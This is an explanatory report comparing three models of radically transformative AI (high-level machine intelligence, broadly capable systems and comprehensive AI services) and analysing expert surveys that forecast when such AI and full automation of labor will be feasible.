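# Three Models of Radically Transformative AI: High-Level Machine Intelligence, Broadly Capable Systems and Comprehensive AI Services

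## What radically transformative AI means and where the three proposals come from

Radically transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The transformative potential of artificial intelligence*, use the term to distinguish change on that scale from smaller changes that people also call transformative. The term specifies the size of the change but not the kind of AI that would cause it. Three proposals try to describe that AI: high-level machine intelligence, a broadly capable system, and comprehensive AI services.

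### Defining AI by ability or by effect

One way to define advanced AI is by what it can do, usually in comparison with people. Human-level AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI) are defined this way, as machines that can carry out the intellectual tasks that a person can. The comparison is familiar and could in principle be tested, but it can mislead. Computers already beat people at chess and store far more information, so a machine at least as good as people in every domain would be far better in many. The first "human-level" AI would therefore be superhuman in many ways, according to Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world*, and would probably fail in ways no person does.

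The other way is to define AI by what it does to society. This avoids the comparison with human minds, but it is harder to picture because the definition doesn't describe the system. Machines that could do the work of most people would almost certainly change society enormously, but machines that lack many human abilities might change it just as much.

Holden Karnofsky had that second possibility in mind when he wrote the definition that later authors adopted. He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization now called Coefficient Giving, and wanted to know how much a given cause could matter at the extreme. He asked which developments in history had mattered most, and whether anything in AI could compare. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) therefore defines transformative AI as, roughly, AI that brings about "a transition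 comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

He thought AI could bring about such a transition in at least two ways. AI systems might become so broadly capable that they outperform people in a wide array of jobs. Or they might be good at only a few important things. Systems that read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments, for example, could speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did, even if they were useless for most human work. The definition does not involve consciousness or emotion. He also gave a longer version with three alternative conditions, and conceded that neither version strictly implies the other.

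In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser reported that most people who encountered the short definition without knowing the organization's work misunderstood it. They tended to imagine something smaller, which he partly blamed on popular talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than any around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. The comparison omits the agricultural revolution because most of it happened before anyone kept records. By this standard, an AI boom that affected the economy as much as computers did would fall well short of transformative.

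Definitions of transformative AI also differ on speed. Karnofsky thought the change might come quickly, but his short 2016 definition does not require it to. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024), on the economics of transformative AI, attributes the definition to him but adds the condition that the transition take much less time than its predecessors did. AI that remade society over a century and a half would therefore count as transformative under the 2016 definition but might not under the white paper's.

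Some authors define transformative AI by a numerical threshold. Ajeya Cotra, whose work on AI timelines Our World in Data summarizes, sets the threshold at a change in software that raises growth in gross world product to 20–30% a year. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) counted AI as transformative if it replaced people in at least half of economically useful work. They noted in a footnote that people working on AI strategy had not agreed on a threshold.

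### Three levels of change

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone responded by dividing the term into levels, of which a 2019 draft had two. Transformative AI would have effects like those of a single general-purpose technology, meaning one that changes how people produce a wide range of goods and services. Radically transformative AI would have effects like those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The published paper adds a third, lower level called narrowly transformative AI.

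All three levels require practically irreversible change, meaning change that could conceivably be undone, but only through sacrifices nobody could tolerate. For example, a country could in principle give up electricity, but none will. The levels differ in how much of life the change affects (its breadth) and how far it departs from what came before (its extremity).

Narrowly transformative AI would permanently change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Nuclear weapons do not seem to have led, at least directly, to technologies that transformed society more broadly. Transformative AI would change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI would be equally broad, but extreme enough to shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being, such as those Muehlhauser charted. It might even undo conditions that had seemed permanent. Gruetzemacher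 and Whittlestone give the example of the economic inequalities that colonialism left between nations, which radically transformative AI could erase or entrench further.

Karnofsky uses "transformative AI" for the top level of this scale, while Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use the term, without "radically", for the level below.

The scale is rough. The draft assigned irreversible changes a level based on their generality, fundamentality and extremity. The published version uses breadth and extremity, neither of which has a unit of measurement. The authors ask why steam power changed society on a different scale from electricity, but leave the question for later research. A reader can therefore accept that the two cases differ and still not know how to classify a new one.

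Even so, the division is useful in practice because the lower levels may arrive first. The 2019 draft used the term "radical shift" for a scenario in which radically transformative AI appears suddenly, with no lesser transformation first as a warning. It described this scenario as very unlikely and criticized much of AI policy for preparing for little else. The published paper later called it plausible that AI of the middle level would arrive within a decade, possibly through scaled-up language models.

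Forecasters now use a scale based on similar comparisons. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked how important AI would prove by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to Level 8, the "technology of the century", with electricity as the example. They gave 24% to Level 9, with agriculture as the example, and 11% to Level 10. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at prediction, gave nearly the same answers (34%, 23% and 8.5%). These levels match Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's only approximately. But if agriculture marks the start of the radical level, the experts thought AI was as likely to reach that level by 2040 (24% plus 11%) as to stop at the level of electricity.

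### Where the three proposals come from

Because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define the level by its effect on society, they admit that nobody can say for certain in advance which AI systems belong to it. One can only hypothesize about which kinds of system might produce a change of that size. In the 2019 draft they named three examples for the radical level, which are the three proposals.

Katja Grace and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), for a survey of AI researchers, as the state in which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A single machine or many thousands together could meet this definition.

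A broadly capable system is a single AI system that can do a large specified share, such as 90%, of the tasks that people do for pay. It need not match people at everything.

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is Eric Drexler's model of an expanding collection of task-focused AI services, including services that develop new services. In this model, the collection as a whole is generally intelligent, but no single service has to be.

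The 2019 draft credits the term "broadly capable system" to the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues and adds only that Karnofsky "touches on" the notion. The idea is often traced to Karnofsky, but the phrase does not appear in his 2016 post, including its footnotes. He comes closest when he says that future systems might become "very broad in their abilities" and when his longer definition sets a condition about the share of jobs and wages. Even there he writes of "AI systems" in the plural. The requirement of a single system seems to come from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who defined a broadly capable system as one algorithm that people can use for a wide variety of tasks. They contrasted it with narrow AI, which developers build for one task or one class of tasks.

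The same survey contains an early version of the grouping. It suggests that narrow systems could together make up the kind of transformative AI that Drexler describes, and that broadly capable systems come closer to the older ideas of AGI and HLMI as they improve. It accepts both as routes to transformative AI as it defines the term.

One aim of the published paper was to loosen the assumption that radical change can come only from a machine resembling a human mind. The paper notes that no single technology has clearly brought about a radical transformation by itself. Clusters of technologies seem to have done so, perhaps in combination with other social factors, and AI is arguably a method that produces its own cluster, including language processing, computer vision and robotic learning. This is a reason to take a collection of services as seriously as a single powerful system, but not a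 decisive one, because the paper also traces the beginnings of the agricultural and industrial revolutions to one critical technology each, the domestication of plants and steam power respectively.

### Tasks, feasibility and agents

All three proposals are about work, which can be counted in tasks or in occupations. A task is one piece of paid work, such as reviewing a lease, and an occupation is a job made up of many tasks. In an example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, AI might be able to do half the tasks a lawyer typically performs without replacing the lawyer. "90% of tasks" therefore does not mean "90% of jobs". If the remaining 10% of tasks were spread across every occupation, machines could do 90% of all paid tasks without being able to do all of any occupation. The survey measured work in tasks throughout, and its questions did not use the phrase "transformative AI" or any term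 for human-level AI.

Feasibility means that machines could do the work, and adoption means that people use them for it. If a program reads X-rays as well as a radiologist does, the task is feasible for AI, but the program is not adopted until hospitals buy it, regulators permit it and doctors act on its results. The survey questions and the definition of HLMI both concern feasibility. The HLMI definition would be met once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, even if nobody had yet installed one. Karnofsky's short definition also requires adoption, because a machine that nobody uses does not bring about a transition.

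Cost partly links the two. In a footnote to the Open Philanthropy post, Karnofsky allowed that a superintelligence, an AGI or a high-level machine intelligence (in the older sense of a system that does most human professions at least as well as a typical person) might not meet his longer definition if it cost too much to compete with human workers. He considered this a minor gap because computing tends to get cheaper fairly quickly. That is reasonable as far as price goes, but law and habit can also limit the use of a cheap machine.

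The last distinction is between an agent and a service. An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal over time. In CAIS, a service delivers a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources and time. A translation service takes in a contract, returns it in French and stops. An agent with the goal of winning French customers would choose which documents to translate and whom to approach, then decide what to try next month if nobody replied. Breadth is separate from agency. A single system could handle nearly every kind of paid task but do each one only on request, while a chess program pursues a goal over many moves and can do nothing else. Drexler argues against picturing advanced AI as an AGI agent, which combines breadth and agency in one generally intelligent system with open-ended goals.

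## High-level machine intelligence: what the definition requires

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. They wanted a more exact version of what people call "human-level AI" and "general AI", and defined HLMI as the state in which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The full wording, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) give with the 2023 survey results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, also tells respondents to ignore aspects of tasks "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The latest survey, published in September 2026, kept the definition, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak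 a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

### The clauses one by one

"Unaided" excludes teams of people and machines, however productive they are. Programming at AI companies is a good test case. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that by November 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 90% of the code the company merged. On a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, Anthropic put over 90% of its work at or above the fourth level, "AI collaborates". Collaboration isn't enough for HLMI, but the definition doesn't say how to divide work into tasks, and the division affects whether a machine counts as unaided. For example, Claude might write a function to a colleague's specification unaided, while people still decide what the software should do and check that it does it.

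"Every task" includes rare and unusually hard tasks, and manual work as well as desk work. Machines that did all the world's office work but couldn't install the wiring in a new house would not meet the definition. The clause therefore covers much more than most current measurements of AI do. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested language models on more than 6,000 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation involves. They chose only text-based tasks that a language model could address. They project that, if recent trends continue, models will complete most such tasks with 88–97% success by 2030. Even 100% success would not meet the definition, because these tasks exclude manual work such as wiring a house.

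Their projection is also for work of "minimally sufficient quality", whereas HLMI requires machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people. A surgical robot that matched human surgeons at ten times the cost would fail both requirements. One that matched them at a tenth of the cost would still fail because it was no better than they were, even though hospitals would have good reason to buy it.

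The definition of HLMI compares machines with "human workers" but doesn't specify which workers. Some narrower milestones in the 2016 survey were more specific. A machine had to fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee, but had to outrun the fastest people in a five-kilometer race. Under the HLMI definition, a program that diagnoses illness better than the median doctor but worse than the best specialists would meet the standard for diagnosis only if the comparison is with the median doctor. The price comparison is also ambiguous, because wages differ from place to place. A cleaning robot that costs ten dollars an hour is cheaper than a cleaner in Zurich but not one in Dhaka.

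The exception for being human applies to aspects of a task, not necessarily to the whole task. A machine need not be acceptable to a court as a juror, but it would still have to weigh testimony and argue about a verdict better than jurors do. The word "intrinsically" is harder to apply. If a patient prefers a human therapist because she expects better advice, a good enough machine could prove her wrong, so the exception doesn't apply. If she wants another person to listen to her, no machine can provide that, and the exception applies. Many patients presumably want both, and the definition includes no rule for separating the two.

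The phrase "feasibility, not adoption" excludes delays caused by law, habit and slow purchasing. For 39 narrower tasks in the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues defined "feasible" to mean that one of the best-resourced labs could build the system in under a year if it chose to. If the word means the same for HLMI, a bricklaying robot that a lab could build within a year, but won't because it expects no profit, counts as if it existed. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions*, calls the delay between feasibility and adoption the "diffusion gap". He measures it from when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when it actually does half of them, and gives a 50% chance that it will be shorter than ten years.

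### What the definition leaves open

The definition uses the plural "machines", so it doesn't settle whether one system or many would do the work. It also leaves open whether the machines would be agents. Running a company is paid work, so the machines would together have to keep a plan going for years. A single agent might do that, or many services might, each finishing a bounded piece of the work.

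The definition also leaves open how anyone would build the machines. Grace and colleagues adapted it from an earlier one in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which also defined HLMI by what it can do. Müller and Bostrom asked their respondents which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI. Among people recruited through conferences on AGI, 46% chose whole brain emulation, or copying the workings of a brain in software. None of the respondents from a list of the most-cited AI researchers did. The two groups could still forecast the same event despite disagreeing about the method.

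### Two other definitions of HLMI

Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine intelligence that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They avoided the phrase "human-level intelligence" because it provoked resistance, and chose a new term so that respondents wouldn't associate the questionnaire with any particular camp. They later regretted leaving "most" vague. It could mean most kinds of profession or the professions that most working people do, which might be a fairly short list of common jobs.

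Toby Walsh reused Müller and Bostrom's definition in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), with "a computer" doing the work. Grace and colleagues described Walsh's question as "almost identical" to their own, yet in the same paper they described their definition as more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's. The shared name seems to have caused some confusion even among the people who wrote the questions.

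The third definition comes from a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which used the abbreviation HLMI for two definitions. Researchers who had answered the earlier survey saw the 2016 wording again, so that each person's answers could be compared across the two surveys. New respondents saw a definition of "human-level machine intelligence", which requires that machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The relevant tasks are those in O*NET. Unlike the 2016 wording, this definition fixes both the list of tasks and the human standard, but it drops the condition on cost.

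| | Grace and colleagues | Müller and Bostrom | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task | Most professions | Over 90% of O*NET tasks |
| Quality | Better than human workers | At least as good as a typical human | Better than the median person paid for the task in 2019 |
| Cost | Lower than human workers | No condition | No condition |
| Number of machines | One or many | One | One or many, taken together |
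| Work reserved for people | Ignore that aspect of the task | No provision | Ignore the whole task |

The verdicts can differ, as an imaginary economy illustrates. Suppose it has 100 occupations with 20 tasks each, for a total of 2,000. A single AI system, equipped with robots, does every task in 75 of the occupations better than the best workers and at half the cost. In each of the other 25, which include surgery and plumbing, it does only the 10 tasks that don't need skilled hands, also better and more cheaply than people. It can therefore do 1,500 + 250 = 1,750 tasks, or 87.5% of the total.

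The system is HLMI by Müller and Bostrom's definition because it can carry out three-quarters of all professions. It narrowly misses Zhang and colleagues' definition and is 250 tasks short of Grace and colleagues'. If engineers improve the robots' hands so that the system can do 18 of the 20 tasks in each of those 25 occupations, the total rises to 1,950 tasks, or 97.5%. That satisfies Zhang and colleagues' definition but not Grace and colleagues', which requires all 2,000.

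Machines could also pass Zhang and colleagues' test but fail Müller and Bostrom's. If they did 19 of the 20 tasks in every occupation, they would pass the first test at 95%, but might not be able to carry out a single profession from start to finish. Neither of these two definitions is simply a weaker version of the other. Grace and colleagues note that their definition is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's on breadth, quality and cost, but it is looser on the number of machines. A million single-purpose programs might satisfy it even if none of them could do most professions.

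### Full automation of labor

The same surveys ask some respondents about occupations instead of tasks. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor is reached when all occupations are fully automatable. The instructions about jury service and feasibility apply here too, so despite its name, full automation of labor doesn't require anyone to have lost a job.

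Full automation seems to follow from HLMI. If an occupation is just a set of tasks, and machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then they can do every occupation better and more cheaply too. Full automation should also arrive no later than HLMI, because it requires machines to be able to do only the tasks that make up occupations, while HLMI requires them to be able to do every task. It could arrive earlier if some tasks belong to no occupation.

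Grace and colleagues reason similarly but more cautiously, saying that HLMI seems either to imply full automation or to suggest that it is close. Yet researchers in every survey so far have placed full automation more than half a century after HLMI, and the people who run the surveys still can't explain the gap, as Portfolio reports.

One possibility is that an occupation involves more than its listed tasks. A lawyer researches precedents, drafts documents and negotiates, but also notices during a negotiation that the draft needs to change. Separate machines might do each listed task well and still handle the case badly. They might also cost more in combination, if passing work between them takes time and produces errors. The implication still holds if coordinating the work counts as a task, since "every task" then includes it, but a respondent who thinks of tasks as short, separate exercises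 probably doesn't count it.

Grace and colleagues suggest two other ways respondents might understand the questions differently. "Occupation" may bring physical work to mind when "task" does not. Respondents may also take full automation to require adoption, although the question tells them not to. The wording may encourage this, since the 2022 questionnaire from AI Impacts (2022), the organization behind the surveys, asked how likely it was that full automation of labor "will happen" within a given number of years, which sounds more like a change in the economy than a technical possibility. Both suggestions are conjectures based on the researchers' experience of testing questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the later journal version, leaves them out of its discussion of the gap. It says that participants may see tasks and occupations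 as less closely connected, or that other differences between the questions may have mattered. Only the HLMI questions told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the questions on full automation began with a series about particular occupations.

### Is "every task" too strict?

The main objection to HLMI as a picture of radically transformative AI is that society may be transformed long before machines can do everything. HLMI arrives only when machines can do the last remaining task, which may not matter much. If machines could do all scientific research, manufacturing and farming but people were still better at repairing antique clocks, HLMI would not have arrived. AI could also transform society while falling far short of HLMI, as in Karnofsky's example of AI that greatly speeds up science but is useless for most human work.

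The surveys themselves include an argument that requires much less than HLMI. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to judge the claim that if AI systems did "nearly all research and development", the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. That claim may be wrong, but it doesn't require machines that can do plumbing or nursing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* argues from public evidence that the leading companies are already close to handing over the execution of AI research work to AI. If that is right, AI could come close to doing nearly all the research and development in one important field while much manual work remained beyond it. On timing, then, the objection seems correct that the date of HLMI is a poor estimate of when radical change will begin.

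The strict threshold has the advantage of being easier to recognize, because a lower one requires people to agree on how much is enough and how to count it. A Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026 defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five. The poll is small, and the respondents may disagree about what current systems can do as well as about what counts as "a wide range". Requiring "every" task leaves less room for disagreement about the range.

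However, finding one task that people still do better or more cheaply is enough to show that HLMI has not arrived, while showing that it has arrived would require evidence about every task, including those for which nobody has tried to build a machine. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem with much smaller milestones. They thought that language models might already be able to write a good high-school history essay, but knew of nobody who had tested recent models on this. They had replaced "feasible" with "achieved and made public" in their own milestones to make it easier to tell whether a forecast had come true, but the definition of HLMI still rests on feasibility.

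## What AI researchers forecast about high-level machine intelligence

Grace and colleagues defined HLMI so that they could ask AI researchers when it would be feasible. They have run this survey, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, four times (in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024) with nearly the same questions. In 2023, the respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance that HLMI would be feasible by 2047. Grace and colleagues calculated that year from the answers of 1,714 people, so it may not match any one person's answer, and it depends on how they asked for the numbers and how they combined them.

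### How three answers per person become one date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a probability and a year. Grace and colleagues ask half the respondents, chosen at random, in how many years HLMI will be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. They ask the other half how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years.

Three points don't supply a probability for every year, so Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each person's answers. They use the gamma distribution, whose cumulative curve starts at zero on the date of the survey, climbs, and flattens out as it approaches 100%. Two adjustable numbers control how soon and how steeply it climbs. They then average the curves of all the respondents. If F₁(t) is the first person's probability that HLMI will be feasible by year t, and there are N people, the aggregate is

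F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

Suppose only two people answer the survey. Ana thinks there is a 90% chance of HLMI by 2040, and Ben thinks there is a 10% chance. The average is 50%, so the survey's 50% date is 2040, although neither of them thinks the chance is 50%. If Ana's own 50% date is 2032 and Ben's is 2150, the average of those dates is 2091, not 2040.

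Averaging the years directly would be worse, because a single answer of "a million years" can dominate the mean. In the 2023 survey, for example, among respondents who named a year for a 50% chance of full automation of labor, the mean answer was about 784,000 years and the median was 70. These figures come from *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), which reanalyzed the 2023 data and published the raw answers.

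Adamczewski also criticized the gamma curve. It has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of a person's three points exactly, but usually not all three. In one case, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. His criticism is right about individual forecasts, but the aggregate hardly changed when he replaced the gamma with curves that pass through all three points.

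The choice of average matters more. If a third person joins Ana and Ben and agrees with Ben, the mean probability for 2040 is 37% but the median is 10%. Adamczewski used the median, though he had very low confidence that it was an improvement. In the real data, the median curve starts below the mean and later rises above it. The mean is higher early on because a minority assign high probabilities to the near future, and lower later because another minority expect a very long wait.

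### The results of the four surveys

The table gives the years in which the aggregate forecast reached 50%. The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues and from AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, and the last row comes from Portfolio's account of the fourth survey. The gaps are calculated by subtraction.

| Survey | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
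| 2016 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | About 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

For the first two surveys, the researchers invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. In 2016 they compared 406 respondents with 399 people who hadn't replied, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents. In 2023 the researchers added three more conferences and a journal, wrote to around 20,000 people and received 2,778 responses. Respondents from the new venues had similar opinions to those from the old ones, so the added venues probably don't explain why the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer in a single year.

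The aggregate forecast reaches a 10% chance much sooner than a 50% chance. For HLMI, the 10% date was 2029 in the 2022 survey and 2027 in the 2023 survey. For full automation, it was 2037 in the 2023 survey. If 2027 ends without HLMI, that will be very weak evidence about the forecast's quality, because events with a 10% chance usually don't happen.

An independent survey from around the same time as the first gave similar dates. In 2017, Walsh asked a looser question and got median forecasts of 2061 from AI researchers and 2065 from robotics researchers. Grace and colleagues compare these with a date of 2057 from their own survey.

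The fourth survey is harder to assess because this report relies on a press account of its results. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The results came out in September 2026, but the respondents had answered in December 2024, so even the newest forecasts in the series predate all the AI results of 2025 and 2026.

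Between 2016 and 2024, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. Up to 2022, the wait shortened mostly because time passed, since the forecast date moved only one year earlier. The next two surveys moved it 18 years earlier. Someone who is confident that their forecast will soon be earlier should make it earlier now, so the recent trend is not enough to conclude that the next survey will give a date in the 2030s. Either the 2024 respondents had no such confidence, or the aggregate forecast is slow to reflect what they know.

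### Asking for a year and asking for a probability

A person who answers "20 years" when asked how soon HLMI will be 50% likely should answer "50%" when asked how likely it is within 20 years. Each respondent sees only one version of the question, so the surveys don't show whether any one person is consistent. Researchers can still compare the two halves of the sample, whose answers should agree because Grace and colleagues assigned respondents to each half at random.

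In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents asked for the probability of HLMI by fixed years gave answers that put it later than respondents asked for the year it would reach a fixed probability. In 2023, the group asked for years gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI. The group asked for probabilities gave a median of only 30% for the next 20 years, and their median reached 50% only at 40 years. After curve-fitting and averaging, the 50% date was 17 years away for the group asked for years and 34 years away for the group asked for probabilities.

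Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. The 24-year wait implied by their headline forecast of 2047 therefore combines two sets of answers that differ by a factor of two. One guess is that the gap arises because asking about 40 years from now makes 40 years seem like a reasonable wait, but the surveys don't test this.

The effect distorts comparisons between surveys less than it distorts any single date. Even the half of the 2023 sample with the later forecast expected HLMI in 34 years, sooner than the 37 years forecast by the combined 2022 sample. The survey team also tested the change among respondents who supplied years and found it unlikely to be chance (p = .0001). So AI researchers did expect HLMI sooner in 2023 than in 2022.

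### Why full automation comes so much later

The gap between forecasts for HLMI and for full automation of labor is the larger framing effect, if it is one, and it doesn't depend on the fitted curves. When asked about the next 20 years, the median respondent in 2023 gave HLMI a 30% chance and full automation a 2% chance.

Some of the possible explanations that Grace and colleagues offer fit their data better than others. One possible explanation is that only the HLMI questions told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Suppose that this were the whole explanation, and that major disruption would rule out full automation for the period. To lower the probability from 30% to 2%, respondents would have to think that science had only about a one-in-fifteen chance of avoiding major disruption over 20 years. This estimate is rough because the two medians come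 from different groups of people, but few researchers can be that pessimistic.

Another suggestion is that "occupation" makes people think of physical work. Grace and colleagues asked the same respondents to name an existing occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Most of the common answers weren't manual trades. The largest category was computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment and media (39). Healthcare includes surgeons, who do need skilled hands, but respondents picturing plumbers and electricians would presumably have named those jobs.

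The way the question was asked may partly explain why respondents expected full automation to come later than HLMI. Before giving a date for full automation, they gave dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and for another that they thought would be among the hardest to automate. This may have reminded them that full automation can't happen until the last occupation is automated. People asked about HLMI didn't do this exercise, so they may have pictured typical tasks and overlooked the hardest ones. This explanation seems to fit the evidence best, and it would be easy to test by asking some HLMI respondents to name the hardest task before they give a date.

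The gap also varies between surveys. From 2016 to 2022, the date for HLMI moved one year closer while the date for full automation moved 28 years further away. Part of the reason may be that respondents are so divided on full automation. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents with probabilities near zero and another near 100%, much like Ben and Ana. When a sample splits like that, a modest change in the size of either cluster can move the 50% date by decades.

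Adamczewski proposes treating the questions about tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question and pooling the answers with equal weight. The pooled forecast, using medians, is a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He wanted a single headline forecast partly because readers were already choosing one themselves. Of 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, seven reported a date for HLMI or full automation. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, the earlier of the two, and one gave both.

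Pooling is a problem if respondents understood the two questions as being about different events, because 2073 would then be the date of neither. Adamczewski replies that Grace and colleagues already pool the fixed-year and fixed-probability answers, which also disagree badly. That is a fair point about consistency, but those two versions plainly concern the same event, and it is less clear that the questions about tasks and occupations do.

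### Who answers, and how well they forecast

A low response rate is a problem only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace describes guarding against this with a vague invitation, payments of about $50, and many reminders. About 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to reply, and Grace and colleagues found that this group expected HLMI 11 years sooner than others did. A more complete sample might therefore have given a slightly earlier date.

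Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia. People inside the companies may know more about unreleased systems, but they also have more motive to believe in them.

Even a perfect sample of AI researchers would not be a sample of trained forecasters. Grace lists the inconsistency and unreliability of experts' predictions among the survey's main weaknesses. Among the 2023 respondents who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI, estimates ranged from 7 years away at the 15th percentile to 50 at the 85th, so most of them must be very wrong. Few seem to realize how much they disagree, since only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the timing.

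Grace points out that a group's forecast can be accurate even when its members' individual forecasts are not. This happens when their errors cancel out, but the framing effects suggest that some errors don't, since a change of wording moves a whole group's answers in the same direction. A larger sample doesn't correct these shared errors. It narrows the confidence band around the average curve, as it did in 2023, but doesn't reduce disagreement among the respondents.

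The researchers also estimated timelines less directly, by asking people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, and projecting that pace forward. The median projection was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. This mildly supports the earlier date, but human-level performance in one area of AI is much less than human-level performance at every task.

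Grace defends the surveys by arguing that AI policy already rests on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates.

### The 2023 milestones and the results of 2026

The surveys also cover narrower milestones, some of which can be checked sooner. In 2023, respondents gave 33 of 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible for AI within ten years. The six exceptions included researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper (50% chance by 2042), proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals (by 2045), and solving a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (by 2050). The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

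A different panel was more optimistic about the last of these. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Helping is easier than solving, so the two forecasts may be closer than they look.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a collection of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) that many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

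A proof in Lean shows that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the theorem is important, and top journals reject many correct theorems. The 2045 milestone requires work that such journals would accept. If they would accept even a few of the papers, the milestone was reached about 19 years before the date by which researchers gave it a 50% chance.

Whether the open-problem milestone has been met is less certain. In September 2026, OpenAI said the same model had produced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and are the subject of a Millennium Prize problem. To meet the milestone, mathematicians outside OpenAI would have to check and accept the argument, and confirm that it solves the prize problem.

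For the milestone of writing a high-quality machine-learning paper, the evidence in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* is about coding and carrying out research. Writing such a paper also involves choosing a worthwhile question and recognizing when a result is wrong, so a company could hand most of the execution to AI without AI reaching this milestone.

One milestone reached early would not show that the forecasts were bad. A 50% chance by 2045 still allows some chance by 2026, and with 39 milestones a few surprises are likely. A proper test would compare the outcomes for all 39 with the probabilities respondents gave. There are also signs that some forecasts were too early. Researchers in the later surveys gave later dates for 15 of 18 tasks that appeared in the 2016 survey. Among the four occupations, they gave later dates than in 2016 for truck drivers, surgeons and salespeople, and an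 earlier date only for AI researchers.

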